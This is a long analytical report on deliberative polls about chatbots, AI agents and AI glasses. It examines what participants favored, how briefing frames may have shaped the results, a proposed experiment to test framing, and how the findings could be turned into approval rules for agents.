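After deliberation, 76.3 percent of Germans, 69.2 percent of Spaniards, 68.0 percent of Brazilians and 61.3 percent of Americans favored chatbots that respond to emotional cues, provided the chatbot tells users about it. The net change was significant in Germany and Spain. Participants in 2024 also favored humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and the 2025 poll on glasses again found broad support, so this view has recurred in every year of polling.

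Only 56.2 percent of Germans supported chatbots that use conversational tactics to draw out a user's deepest feelings, 20 points fewer than supported chatbots that respond to cues. People also disagree about whether such chatbots help. In 2023, agreement that people will feel less lonely with AI chatbots rose after deliberation by 10.6 points in Spain and 7.6 in Germany, but hardly at all in Brazil. In 2024, a similar statement lost support. The countries, products and briefing all differed between the two years, so neither result can be taken as what people believe once they are informed.

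Participants in the four countries agreed most closely about chatbots that provide information. In each country, between 74.8 and 75.8 percent wanted these chatbots to give consistent and predictable answers rather than edgy ones. Most participants already held this view before deliberation, and only Germany showed a significant net change. Opinion was divided on chatbots meant to amuse, with 47.7 to 55.8 percent preferring edgy and unpredictable answers.

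Answers about offensive content were less coherent. Among Americans, 50.7 percent would let all chatbots say things that some people find offensive if users know about it, but only 38.3 percent would let a chatbot designed as an assistant say such things, even though assistants are chatbots too. The difference may arise because only the proposal on all chatbots required that users be informed. Among Brazilians, support for allowing offensive answers from all chatbots fell from 56.0 to 49.7 percent, a significant net change.

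Among American participants, support for stopping a chatbot with an entertaining personality from answering off-topic questions rose from 42.7 to 58.3 percent. This may not show that they changed their minds, because a third had no firm position at first, including 23.5 percent who said "don't know," and the control group's average rating also rose, by 0.30. The net change of 0.28 was not significant. Support rose by a similar amount in Spain, where the net change was significant.

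### What an agent may do without asking

Participants in the 2025 poll on agents supported using them for repetitive and low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They were more open to risky tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab writes that participants indicated this "in deliberation," which may mean that the finding comes from the discussions rather than the ratings. If so, it shows that safeguards appealed to people who spoke, but it doesn't show how many others agreed.

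The 2024 poll had already found people less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without making clear what they are doing. Participants wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something, and they wanted companies to educate people before they use the technology. But support fell for the statement that more proactive agents are intrusive. People seem to have objected less to agents taking the initiative than to agents acting without showing what they are doing.

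People are careful about money in other settings too. The poll on glasses asked Americans whether they would share personal financial data for AI research if it helped them manage their finances. After deliberation, the average rating was 4.5 among urban participants, 4.6 among suburban ones and 3.1 among rural ones, all below the midpoint. Sharing preferences to get vacation recommendations was rated higher, at about 5.7 in cities and suburbs and 4.1 in rural areas. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which reported these figures, found no significant difference between any two of the areas.

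In the Norwegian poll, by contrast, participants became more supportive of AI in decisions with very high stakes, such as parole. This poll also has the strongest evidence that deliberation caused the change. The gains would be about 1.5 points on the 0-to-10 scale of the other polls, more than any net change in the 2023 poll, while the Norwegian control group hardly moved. According to the abstract on CDDRL's site, support rose because participants learned more about the specific uses.

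So high stakes alone do not turn people against AI. But the Norwegians were judging a tool for public agencies, whereas someone who lets an agent handle their savings may have to bear any losses. Applying the Norwegian result to agents would first require asking people about both uses.

The October 2025 poll on AI policies also concerned decisions about people in workplaces, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of those who develop or deploy the algorithms. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab compared participants with controls both nationally and in Colorado, but the Colorado groups had only 52 and 67 people. With groups that small, two percentages near 50 would have to differ by about 18 points for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. Because the underlying law excludes generative AI, even clear results would be a weak guide to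 how a chatbot or personal agent should behave.

### Who should make the rules for AI glasses

In November 2025, Americans and Indians rated the same proposals about who should decide how people use AI glasses. The table gives the percentage in favor after deliberation.

| Who should decide | US, public | India, public | US, work or school | India, work or school | US, private | India, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
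| Individuals | 67.9 | 71.4 | 49.4 | 61.0 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| The workplace or school | not asked | not asked | 80.4 | 79.6 | not asked | not asked |
| Companies | 23.9 | 53.3 | 34.1 | 55.5 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
| Governments | 38.9 | 74.1 | 36.0 | 70.5 | 15.2 | 47.3 |
| The AI assistant | 19.6 | 50.0 | 18.7 | 48.7 | 16.0 | 41.5 |
| There should be no rules | 24.3 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 36.8 | 45.4 | 47.1 |

Participants in India and the United States agreed that workplaces and schools should set their own rules and that people should decide for themselves in private. American support for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules rose from 62.7 to 80.4 percent. Most of this increase came from people changing their minds, since opposition fell by 12 points and "don't know" answers by only 5. Participants worried about students cheating and about privacy and data security at work. In India, support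 started at 75.0 percent and rose by less than 5 points, so the gap between the two countries largely closed.

Indian and American participants differed on government rules. In India, deliberation raised support for such rules in public places from 64.9 to 74.1 percent, putting it ahead of support for individual choice. Indian participants spoke of the government's authority over public affairs, while Americans doubted their government's motives, competence and ability to enforce rules.

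The table exaggerates the difference because Indian participants endorsed more options in general. For public places, they supported an average of about 2.5 of the four possible decision-makers, compared with 1.5 for Americans. They were also more likely to agree that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions (50.9 percent, compared with 20 percent of Americans). That may also reflect a general tendency to agree, or the platform may really have seemed pushier in Hindi. Comparing how the options ranked within each country avoids much of this problem. Governments ranked first in India and a distant second in the United States, so the two countries do disagree, but by less than the gap between 74.1 and 38.9 percent suggests.

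Among Indian participants, support for letting the AI assistant decide in public fell from 62.4 to 50.0 percent, but only 39.9 percent were opposed. These figures do not support the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's conclusion that Indian participants rejected leaving decisions to the assistant. The report also gives final Indian support for always-on glasses as 29.4 percent in its text but 39.4 percent in its table. The tables are the better source for the numbers. The sample does not represent India as a whole, since only 17.6 percent of the participants lived in rural areas and 44.9 percent had a university degree.

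### Whether AI has a positive impact

The lab has asked about the impact of AI in each of Meta's polls since 2023, combining three questions about participants' everyday lives, work environments and personal lives.

| Year | Country | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 | +4.1 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 | +4.6 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 | +8.8 |
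| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 | +4.6 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 | +11.7 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 | +11.5 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 | +8.4 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 | +1.1 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 | +11.8 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7 | 82.3 | +4.6 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 | +9.0 |

The share who saw a positive impact rose in all 11 samples. If deliberation were equally likely to raise or lower it, this would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. But the reports on the 2023 and 2025 polls do not subtract the change in the control groups on this question, so some of the increase could come from the news or from people trying AI tools between the surveys.

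The American level before deliberation fell by 11.6 points between 2023 and 2025. With samples of 393 and 319, sampling error alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so either opinion worsened or the later poll attracted different people. The gap after deliberation was 7.2 points, which could be chance. The lab's text gives the gap after deliberation as 9.7 points and lists the 47.2 percent under the Industry-Wide Forum, but its table gives 7.2 points and lists the 47.2 percent under the poll on glasses.

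India's starting level of support rose over one year, but by too little to rule out chance. These polls show no sign of a worldwide loss of enthusiasm. The American decline complicates the link between knowledge and support found in Norway, because Pew Research Center's surveys show that far more Americans had used a chatbot by early 2026 than in 2023. Using a product for two years also teaches people about its faults, which a weekend of deliberation may not.

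### How well the findings have aged

Findings about principles have held up better than findings about particular designs. Participants asked for disclosure and control over their data whether the product was a text chatbot, an agent or smart glasses. Since these polls covered nine countries on five continents, a company can rely on both requests as a starting point.

In 2023, participants distinguished chatbots for information from chatbots for amusement, and many wanted each kind to serve only its own purpose. Those answers are harder to use now that one general assistant does both. A company could still apply the distinction within a conversation, giving predictable answers about medicine and less predictable ones when the user asks for a joke, but nobody asked participants whether they would like that.

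Disclosure rules also need more detail to cover agents. A reminder every few questions suits a typed conversation, but it does not settle what an agent should say when it phones a restaurant, where the person who needs to know is the one who answers. Asking for approval of the final action can also come too late to protect the user at the most sensitive step. For example, an agent may have shared a user's medical history with six clinics before it asks permission to book an appointment at one of them.

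Opinions may have changed as the products did, and the polls are poorly designed to detect this. The lab publishes results as a series over several years for only one question, the one on positive impact. The other questions changed with each product, and the countries changed too, so a difference between 2023 and 2025 could come from the wording, the sample or a real shift in opinion. The lab could easily fix this by including the same five or six proposals in every poll, on matters such as disclosure, memory and approval before payment, and by returning to at least two of the same countries each time.

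## Testing whether framing produced the result

Americans who read and discussed the briefing on AI glasses became more opposed to letting the glasses decide when to record. Nobody knows what they would have concluded from a different but equally accurate briefing, because no published poll on AI behavior has given competing briefings to different participants. Sponsors and skeptics therefore rely on experiments about other subjects, a partial test within the glasses poll, and a study in which people discussed the same proposals with chatbots.

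### Restating the facts or choosing which ones to stress

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of a framing effect in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When they described the safer program as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same program, only 22 percent chose it. Researchers call this equivalence framing, because the two descriptions state the same facts. A poll organizer could likewise describe an AI agent as booking the right flight 95 times in 100 or the wrong one 5 times in 100.

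In emphasis framing, a writer stresses some true considerations over others. A briefing can introduce an agent as an assistant that saves its user time, or as a company's software with access to its user's bank account. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead readers to think about different things.

A shift caused by equivalence framing is a mistake, since nobody has learned anything. But emphasis may change people's minds for good reasons. For example, someone who grows warier of AI glasses after reading about their effect on bystanders, which they had never considered, has learned something. Druckman (2001) reviewed the ways framing effects seem to show that citizens are incompetent, and concluded that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Emphasis is still a problem for the pollsters' claim that the second survey shows what an informed public would conclude.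 If two accurate briefings lead to different conclusions, there is no single conclusion that an informed public would reach.

Framing probably affects opinions most when the subject is new. Most adults have paid taxes and heard politicians argue about them, so they can check a slanted description of a tax against what they already know. Few know from experience how annoying a 5 percent error rate is in an AI agent. Before deliberating, 14.9 percent of the American participants had no opinion on glasses that ask permission to record, and another 14.4 percent chose the middle of the scale.

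People also understand a new device by comparing it with an old one. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants said society had adapted to smartphones and expected similar etiquette to develop for glasses. If they had compared glasses to security cameras instead, they might have wanted licenses and warning signs. But information is also most useful to people who know least, so large shifts on a new subject would be likely whether framing or information caused them.

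### Deliberating inside a frame

Participants can hear arguments on both sides of every proposal without questioning how the organizers defined the problem. Barisione (2012) argued this in *Framing a Deliberation. Deliberative Democracy and the Challenge of Framing Processes* by examining the briefing for Tomorrow's Europe. This 2007 deliberative poll brought 367 citizens from 27 countries to Brussels for two days. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66 to 42 percent, the poll's largest shift of opinion.

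The briefing listed arguments for and against four approaches to pensions in separate columns, but a reader could weigh all 18 arguments and still take it for granted that pensions are a problem of cost. It opened by saying that Europe was aging and warning that fewer workers would have to support more pensioners. The only two items under "Facts" were about the same trend. Three of the four approaches came at pensioners' expense, and a closing question mentioned the need to avoid "unbearably high" contributions and taxes. Only the last four arguments dealt with matters such as fairness to people who had worked physically demanding jobs or the risk of losing private savings.

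In Barisione's terms, the briefing lacked a counterframe, a rival account of what the issue is about. Counterarguments do not supply one if they all accept the same account. He does not accuse anyone of manipulation, and thinks a frame can be most powerful when it seems so obvious that the organizers do not notice it.

The three proposals on what AI glasses may record have a similar limitation, because all of them are written from the wearer's point of view, with phrases such as "my environment," "my involvement" and "interrupt my experience." Participants did worry about bystanders' privacy, but they could express that worry only by rating arrangements between the wearer and the device. The most popular proposal, with 85.5 percent support, was that the wearer should control recording. That protects bystanders from the software but not from the wearer. To test the opposite framing, a poll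 could propose that people should be able to stop a stranger's glasses from recording them.

Organizers make many framing choices without much thought. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, which draws on the planning of one deliberative event, describes framing decisions, "some of them more conscious than others", and argues that they influence participants' opinions and the outcome. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, argues that the power to make these decisions lies with whoever governs the event, since the same people set its remit and choose its experts.

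The evidence that such choices change results is weaker. Barisione analyzed what the organizers of Tomorrow's Europe wrote, and that analysis cannot show whether their emphasis changed anyone's mind. Participants may have accepted a later retirement age because the argument about costs was good. He acknowledges this and writes that only an experiment designed for the purpose could separate the power of a frame from the force of the better argument.

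### When talk weakens a frame

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson tested part of this question in an experiment reported in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests. Some then discussed the issue with people who had read the same article, some discussed it in groups that included readers of both articles, and some didn't discuss it. The framing effect persisted after discussion among people who had read the same article but disappeared after discussion in mixed groups. The framing effects also tended to be short-lived.

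Defenders of deliberative polls can cite the mixed groups, because random assignment also puts people with different experiences together. Barisione also accepts that deliberation can neutralize frames if participants encounter truly different perspectives. But everyone in a deliberative poll reads the same briefing, just as members of the groups where discussion did not help all read the same material. Whether discussion weakens the briefing's frame therefore depends on the experiences and views participants already have.

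A trade unionist will bring a rival frame to a discussion of pensions without any help from the organizers, but far fewer people arrive with one for AI agents. Suppose that 5 percent of participants already think of agents mainly as a threat to their jobs, and that the briefing treats agents as a consumer product. A random group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one of these people, who then has a few 45-second turns to change how the others see the question. In the other 60 percent of groups, nobody raises the threat to jobs unless the discussion happens to lead there.

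*Deliberative Distortions* (2022) examined convergence, movement toward extremes and domination in 372 small groups, but its findings cannot rule out a framing effect. A frame in the shared briefing could move every group in the same direction without producing any of those patterns.

### Separating the reading from the talking

Whoever drafts the briefing matters a great deal if most of the change in participants' views comes from reading it, but participants have more chance to correct a slant if the change comes from discussion.

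Cynthia Farrar, James Fishkin and colleagues found a simple way to separate the two in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010). Their deliberative poll in the New Haven area of Connecticut covered two issues, the expansion of a local airport and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed revenue sharing first, with a survey in between. At that point everyone had received the same materials on both issues but had discussed only one, so the survey could isolate the effect of the sessions. The sessions hardly changed opinion on the airport, which people had been arguing about for years, but had a much larger effect on revenue sharing, which few had thought about.

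AI agents are more like revenue sharing than like the airport, so the discussions and expert sessions probably change opinion in the AI polls. The organizers could have tested this in 2023, when participants discussed one theme each day, by having half the groups take the themes in reverse order and adding a ten-minute survey on the first evening. This would have cost almost nothing extra.

Other evidence suggests a larger role for information. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (2003), Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a small citizens' jury on a disputed rainforest road in Queensland, Australia. They reported that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion that followed. One small jury is weak evidence, and the jurors could chat with one another during the information phase. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a handbook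 chapter, argues more generally that people can gain much of what deliberation offers by thinking carefully about competing frames, without attending a deliberative event.

The two views are compatible if people change their minds when they meet a consideration that is new to them, whether they read it or hear it from a stranger. On the airport issue, few considerations were still new to participants. The practical question for a poll on AI is then how many of the considerations participants meet come from the briefing. Counting them in the transcripts could answer this.

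The format itself may also frame the issue. In *Is Deliberation Neutral?* (2010), John Gastil, Chiara Bacci and Michael Dollinger pooled attitude changes from many deliberative polls and found that participants tended to move toward more cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist positions. Better-informed people may lean that way, or spending a weekend discussing the common good with fellow citizens may encourage those values whatever the subject. No single sponsor can have caused this shift, because it appeared across polls with different topics and organizers. The rise in favorable views of AI is harder to interpret, because Meta and the Stanford lab were involved in every poll that recorded it.

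### The same proposals in a future full of AI glasses

The poll on AI glasses is the closest this line of work comes to a framing test. Participants rated two versions of the proposals about recording, one for today and one for ten years from now. They also rated two versions of five proposals about who should decide how people use the glasses in public. The table uses the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's figures for the United States. Its last column gives the difference between the two versions, before deliberation and then after it.

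| Percentage in favor, before and after | Today | Future with common use | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process and decide when to record | 18.2 to 16.0 | 21.8 to 16.2 | 3.6 to 0.2 |
| Glasses choose what to record but ask first | 41.3 to 46.0 | 46.9 to 40.5 | 5.6 to 5.5 |
| Wearer controls processing and recording | 72.5 to 85.5 | 74.1 to 82.6 | 1.6 to 2.9 |
| Individuals decide on public use | 59.2 to 67.9 | 56.0 to 66.3 | 3.2 to 1.6 |
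| Companies decide | 22.7 to 23.9 | 15.0 to 20.4 | 7.7 to 3.5 |
| Governments decide | 31.6 to 38.9 | 31.8 to 37.0 | 0.2 to 1.9 |
| The AI assistant decides | 21.5 to 19.6 | 14.6 to 19.7 | 6.9 to 0.1 |
| No rules | 35.8 to 24.3 | 31.6 to 26.2 | 4.2 to 1.9 |

On average, responses to the two versions differed by 4.1 points before deliberation and 2.2 points afterward. A defender of the method could argue that people first reacted to the scenario and then formed opinions that did not depend on it.

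This is weak evidence, because the same people answered both versions in the same survey. Someone who has just opposed always-on glasses will probably recognize the other version of the statement, and may repeat their first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. By the second survey, participants had already seen all the statements, so they were even more likely to notice the repetition. The lab could check whether the gaps narrowed as much in the control group, which would mean that deliberation didn't cause the narrowing.

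Participants also discussed both scenarios, so nobody had heard only about the future before rating it. Barisione cites experimental evidence that opposing frames tend to cancel out when people encounter them together. The close match after deliberation is therefore weak evidence of the effect either scenario would have had alone.

Setting the question in the future changes the facts as well as the emphasis. Several participants said that in ten years the software may be better and the law may have adapted to it. A thoughtful person could oppose automatic recording now and support it then, and the different answers would not be a sign of manipulation.

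In the first survey, before deliberation, all five proposals about public use had lower average ratings for the future than for today. This is odd because the proposals included both government rules and no rules at all, and people who become less keen on government rules should usually become more open to having none. Part of the gap in that survey may therefore come from impatience with rating the same list twice.

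The proposal that the glasses should ask first is the exception to the general agreement. Support rose by 4.7 points in the version about today and fell by 6.3 in the version about the future. Part of the rise came from a larger drop in "don't know" answers, and the average rating did not change significantly in either version. Still, the final gap of 5.5 points is about 18 of the 319 participants. A net difference of 18 would be unlikely to arise by chance if only about 80 participants supported one version but not the other, though it easily could if 150 did. People may find frequent requests for permission reassuring in a new product but tiresome in one that everybody has worn for years. A company should trust the published percentage less for this proposal than for any of the others.

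The lab could improve this test at no extra cost by giving each participant only one of the two scenarios, chosen at random, and comparing the two groups' answers.

### What happened when chatbots replaced the weekend

In a March 2026 experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, people discussed proposals from earlier deliberative polls with a chatbot. The researchers used the polls as a standard for judging the influence of chatbots, but the experiment can also serve as a check on the polls. It covered the proposals from the 2023 poll, which were about chatbots, and 31 others about taxes and benefits, climate policy and voting. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. Individual ratings moved up or down by an average of 1.30 points on the proposals about chatbots and 0.94 on the others.

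The researchers compared each proposal's average change with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, and the association was significant for the 2023 proposals (p = 0.01) and for the other three polls combined (p = 0.02). It was not significant in the control group that discussed travel (p = 0.26 and 0.46), so answering the same questions twice cannot explain it. The association also held within groups defined by political party and by initial attitudes.

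The shifts may be robust, since they appeared without the original briefing, other citizens or a panel. The association on taxes, climate and voting supports this interpretation, because a technology company's briefing on chatbots could not have produced it.

The other possible explanation is that both methods share a frame. Before talking to anyone, participants in both studies rated the same statements, with the same conditions and stated benefits. A person who has just read "if the user is informed" several times may well ask a chatbot about consent. The chatbots were also trained on much the same public commentary that a briefing writer would consult, and perhaps on reports about the 2023 poll. Hewitt and colleagues found little difference in influence among models from six companies, but those models were trained on similar text, so their results are not independent evidence.

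The experiment is good evidence against the narrow charge that a sponsor's briefing text produced the results. It provides little evidence about the broader charge concerning the choice and definition of the questions, since those stayed the same. Even the narrow conclusion applies only to the proposals as a set, because individual proposals can move in opposite directions despite a significant association. The proposals that matter most are those on which the sponsor has money at stake, such as the use of past conversations. Hewitt and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone can examine those proposals separately. They consider divergences that benefit a chatbot's maker especially concerning.

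The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the original deliberative polls, but after the chatbot conversations it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. This isn't true of every AI system, since groups did become less divided with the AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues discuss. People in those groups were responding to each other's opinions, whereas a one-on-one conversation with a chatbot includes nobody else's. Information may strongly influence which way opinions move, while contact with other people may bring them closer together. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies involved different people and very different amounts of time.

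Repeating the chatbot experiment with reworded proposals would be an inexpensive next step. Half the participants could rate and discuss statements about what wearers may do with AI glasses, and the other half could do the same with statements about what bystanders must accept. If the two groups reached different conclusions about the same practice, the shared wording in the original experiment would explain its result better than robust opinion would.

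### An experiment that would settle it

The direct test is to write two good briefings that frame the issue differently and assign them at random. Barisione suggests that organizers write them by asking a wide range of companies, unions, researchers and civil society groups what they think the issue is about, reducing the answers to two or three basic frames, and involving advocates of each frame in producing the materials.

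For AI glasses, one briefing could open with what the glasses do for the wearer and how much control the wearer needs, and the other with the people nearby and what they should have to put up with. Both should contain the same facts and give arguments for and against every proposal, and the same committee should vet both. If one briefing were worse than the other, the experiment would show only that bad briefings mislead people. The briefings would differ in their opening, their examples and the considerations that get the most space. The proposals need wording that favors neither side, for example "AI glasses should record only when the wearer tells them to."

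Each participant would get one of the two briefings before the event. To repeat Druckman and Nelson's comparison, the software would fill some groups with readers of one briefing, some with readers of the other, and some with five of each. The arguments on the screen would have to match the group's briefing, and mixed groups would see both sets. The same experts should hold a separate plenary session for each type of group, so that differences between panels aren't mistaken for differences between briefings.

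People in an information-only arm would read one of the briefings on their own and answer both surveys, without joining a discussion. They may skim the briefing if they expect no discussion, so the organizers should pay a small bonus for correct answers to a quiz on it. The design also needs the usual control group.

How many people this takes depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Half a point on the 0-to-10 scale is a sensible choice, because many of the changes that the 2023 poll attributed to deliberation were about that large. For two arms of equal size, the number needed in each is:

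*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *δ* is the difference to detect. The value 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The p-values in the report on AI glasses imply standard errors of roughly 0.19 to 0.24 for changes among about 300 people. If the lab compared the two surveys as separate samples, those standard errors correspond to a standard deviation of 2.3 to 3.

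1. With a cautious *σ* of 3 and a *δ* of 0.5, each arm needs about 565 people.
2. Taking people's first ratings into account reduces the noise. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement falls by a quarter, to about 425.
3. For people who deliberate, allowing for an intracluster correlation of 0.05 in groups of ten raises the requirement by 45 percent, to about 615, or 62 full groups.

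Readers and controls never meet, so they need only the second figure. The comparison is slightly more precise in mixed groups because it is between people who sat in the same discussion.

| Arm | What people receive | Number who must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Groups with the wearer briefing | Briefing, discussion, experts | 620 |
| Groups with the bystander briefing | Briefing, discussion, experts | 620 |
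| Mixed groups | Five members with each briefing, discussion, experts | 810 |
| Readers of the wearer briefing | Briefing only | 425 |
| Readers of the bystander briefing | Briefing only | 425 |
| Controls | Nothing | 425 |

About 2,050 people would deliberate in this experiment, compared with 1,545 across four countries in the 2023 poll. A sponsor that can afford that poll could afford most of the experiment by running it in one country and leaving out the mixed groups. Splitting an ordinary poll in half would leave too few people in each group. With the 319 Americans who discussed AI glasses, for example, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about one point or more, so finding no framing effect would not rule out a smaller one.

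These numbers are for one proposal. With three main proposals and a Bonferroni correction, every arm needs about a third more people. Showing that discussion shrinks a framing effect also takes a larger sample than showing that the effect exists. The design in the table could reliably detect a shrinkage of about 0.7 points. Detecting 0.5 points would take roughly twice as many people in the single-briefing groups and among the readers.

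It makes sense to start with the readers, because they cost little. If 850 readers hold nearly the same opinions whichever of the two briefings they read, a large framing effect in the full event becomes less likely, though discussion among people with the same briefing could still amplify a small one. If the readers' opinions differ by briefing, the expensive arms are worth paying for.

The organizers should commit in advance to what each result would mean. With 620 people per briefing, the margin of error on the difference would be about 0.35 points. A measured difference of 0.15 or less would rule out a true difference above half a point, and the sponsor could fairly say that the result did not depend on the choice between these two frames. If the two briefings led to different answers among people who only read them, but not among the discussion groups, discussion would have corrected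 for the framing, as its defenders say it does. If the difference disappeared only in groups that mixed readers of both briefings, future polls should give every group both.

If groups with different briefings reached different conclusions even after hearing the experts, the sponsor should publish both percentages and stop describing either as what the informed public wants. Most likely, framing will change the outcome on some questions but not others. Opposition to glasses that record on their own is so lopsided that a new frame would probably not reverse it, but support for glasses that ask first is so close to the midpoint that a half-point shift could change which side is ahead.

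Even a perfect result would apply only to the frames and proposals tested, because participants who read a rival briefing still can't choose an option that the survey leaves out. Someone other than the sponsor should choose the two frames, since the sponsor could pick two that differ in tone but agree on everything it cares about.

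## Turning poll results into rules for AI systems

Participants in the 2025 poll on agents were open to agents handling risky medical and financial tasks, as long as the user approves an action before the agent finalizes it. To build this, an engineer has to know which tasks are risky, what the user sees before approving, and whether the user can turn off approval requests. The summaries from Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab do not specify any of this and give no percentages, though the lab offers a full briefing on request. Whoever writes the rule therefore has a lot of freedom, and can easily attribute choices to the public that it never made.

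### From a finding to a rule for agents

The rule first has to define "high-stakes." In its online survey, the Collective Intelligence Project used the term for handling money, suggesting medical actions and organizing family logistics. Around eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in such settings, even if this makes them slower. But a list of subjects makes a poor definition, because an email to an employer can do far more damage than a financial task such as paying a $4 parking fee.

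Sorting actions by their consequences works better: how much the user could lose, whether anyone can undo the action, whether it reveals something private, and whether someone else would bear the loss. Many in the industry already think this way. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed comments sent to the US standards agency NIST and found that human oversight that varies with risk was among the most repeated requests. The public also cares whether mistakes can be undone. Three-quarters of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents thought automatic refunds for an AI system's financial mistakes were very important.

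The company must then choose a default. Participants' openness depended on approval, so the agent should ask unless the user has decided otherwise. It is less clear whether users should be able to give standing permission, for instance to pay any electricity bill under $200, because they would not be approving each payment. A reasonable compromise is to allow standing permission up to a limit for known recipients, but not for new ones, because fraud is more likely with them.

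How much support is enough depends on which mistake would be worse. Users lose a few seconds per task if a company requires approval unnecessarily, but some may lose their savings if it wrongly drops the requirement. A simple majority could therefore be enough to add the safeguard, while removing it might take two-thirds in every country. If the 503 participants were split about evenly between India and the United States, each country's result has a margin of error of at least 6 points, so 53 percent support would not be a clear majority. The company should set its thresholds before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to treat whatever support it got as sufficient.

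Suppose Americans would let an agent spend up to $50 without asking and Indians would not. A company could apply the stricter rule everywhere, set a different default in each country, or ask each user during setup. Asking each user fits the participants' preference for agents that ask about norms instead of guessing them from a user's location. But users can waive only their own protections. When an action affects someone else, such as a relative whose medical details the agent would share, the stricter rule should apply in both countries.

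Majorities can also overlook people for whom the safeguard does not work. A man with a severe tremor may struggle to confirm ten actions a day on a touchscreen. An elderly woman may approve a transfer because a fraudster on the phone tells her to. A national sample of 250 includes very few people in either situation, so the company has to consult them separately and offer alternatives, such as spoken confirmation or a delay on large transfers.

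The table shows what a draft rule might look like. Its last column separates what the poll contributed from what the designers added.

| Action | What the agent does | Basis in the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and easy to undo, such as reordering printer paper | Acts, then tells the user and offers to undo it | Support for agents on low-risk tasks |
| Costly or hard to undo, such as buying a nonrefundable flight | Shows the recipient, full cost and cancellation terms, then waits for approval | Openness to high-risk tasks with final approval |
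| Sending sensitive information, such as a medical history | Asks before the first disclosure, naming the recipient and the data | A general wish for privacy safeguards |
| Regular payment to a known recipient | Pays without asking, up to a limit the user has set | None |
| Large transfer to a new recipient | Waits for approval, then holds the money for several hours | Final approval, but not the delay |

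The company should publish that last column with the rule so that nobody can later claim the public asked for a spending limit or a delay.

A company can follow this rule and still not protect anyone, because people who see 20 requests a day stop reading them. Before release, the company could test the agent with users and put a wrong amount or recipient in some of the requests. If most users approve the wrong ones, the screen needs redesigning. The company could also show the draft to the original participants and ask whether it is what they meant. In 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab said it would hold calls with participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them about the findings and Meta's response, and asking this question would take ten minutes of such a call.

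### What the companies say they changed

Meta has published more about the effects of its forums than any other sponsor. Its claims vary widely in detail.

| Forum | What followed, according to Meta |
|---|---|
| Metaverse, 2022 | The forum played "a direct role" in adding mute assist, a form of automatic speech detection, to the tools for creators of virtual worlds (Meta's main forum page) |
| Chatbots, 2023 | The results guided features such as user notifications, informed strategy on memory and vulnerable users, and helped a team choose a more neutral default for agents (Meta's page on the 2023 forum) |
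| AI agents, 2024 | No change named (Meta's page on the 2024 forum) |
| AI agents, 2025 | No change named (Meta's page on the Industry-Wide Forum) |
| AI glasses, 2025 | Product teams "receive briefings" (Meta's page on wearables) |

The claim about mute assist is the easiest to check because it concerns a specific feature of a named product. But an outsider can confirm only that the feature exists, and Meta might have added it anyway. The claim about a "more neutral" default is harder to assess without a description of the earlier design. Meta also had commercial reasons to build a chatbot with a memory, whatever the participants said. Verbs like "informed" and "guided" could equally mean that a poll result changed a decision or only that someone mentioned it in a meeting.

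The timing is also vague. In April 2024, Broxmeyer wrote that Meta's teams had been reviewing the 2023 findings because they could help plan future work. By March 2026, Meta was saying on its page that the results had helped shape some of its "most foundational choices to date" in designing generative AI products. Meta does not date any of the changes in between or link to documents that describe them. When the lab released the results of the 2024 forum, it said Meta would share more about how it was using results. Meta partly kept that promise with its list for 2023, but the page on the 2024 forum has no such list.

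The other companies have said less. In the lab's announcement of the 2025 results, Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas," which suggests that Cohere saw them as support for its existing plans. The announcement includes no statement from Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal or DoorDash.

Meta already reports better on its Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews its content decisions, than on the forums. Its Transparency Center has separate pages for the board's recommendations, Meta's regular updates on them and the board's impact. Meta could report on the forums in the same way.

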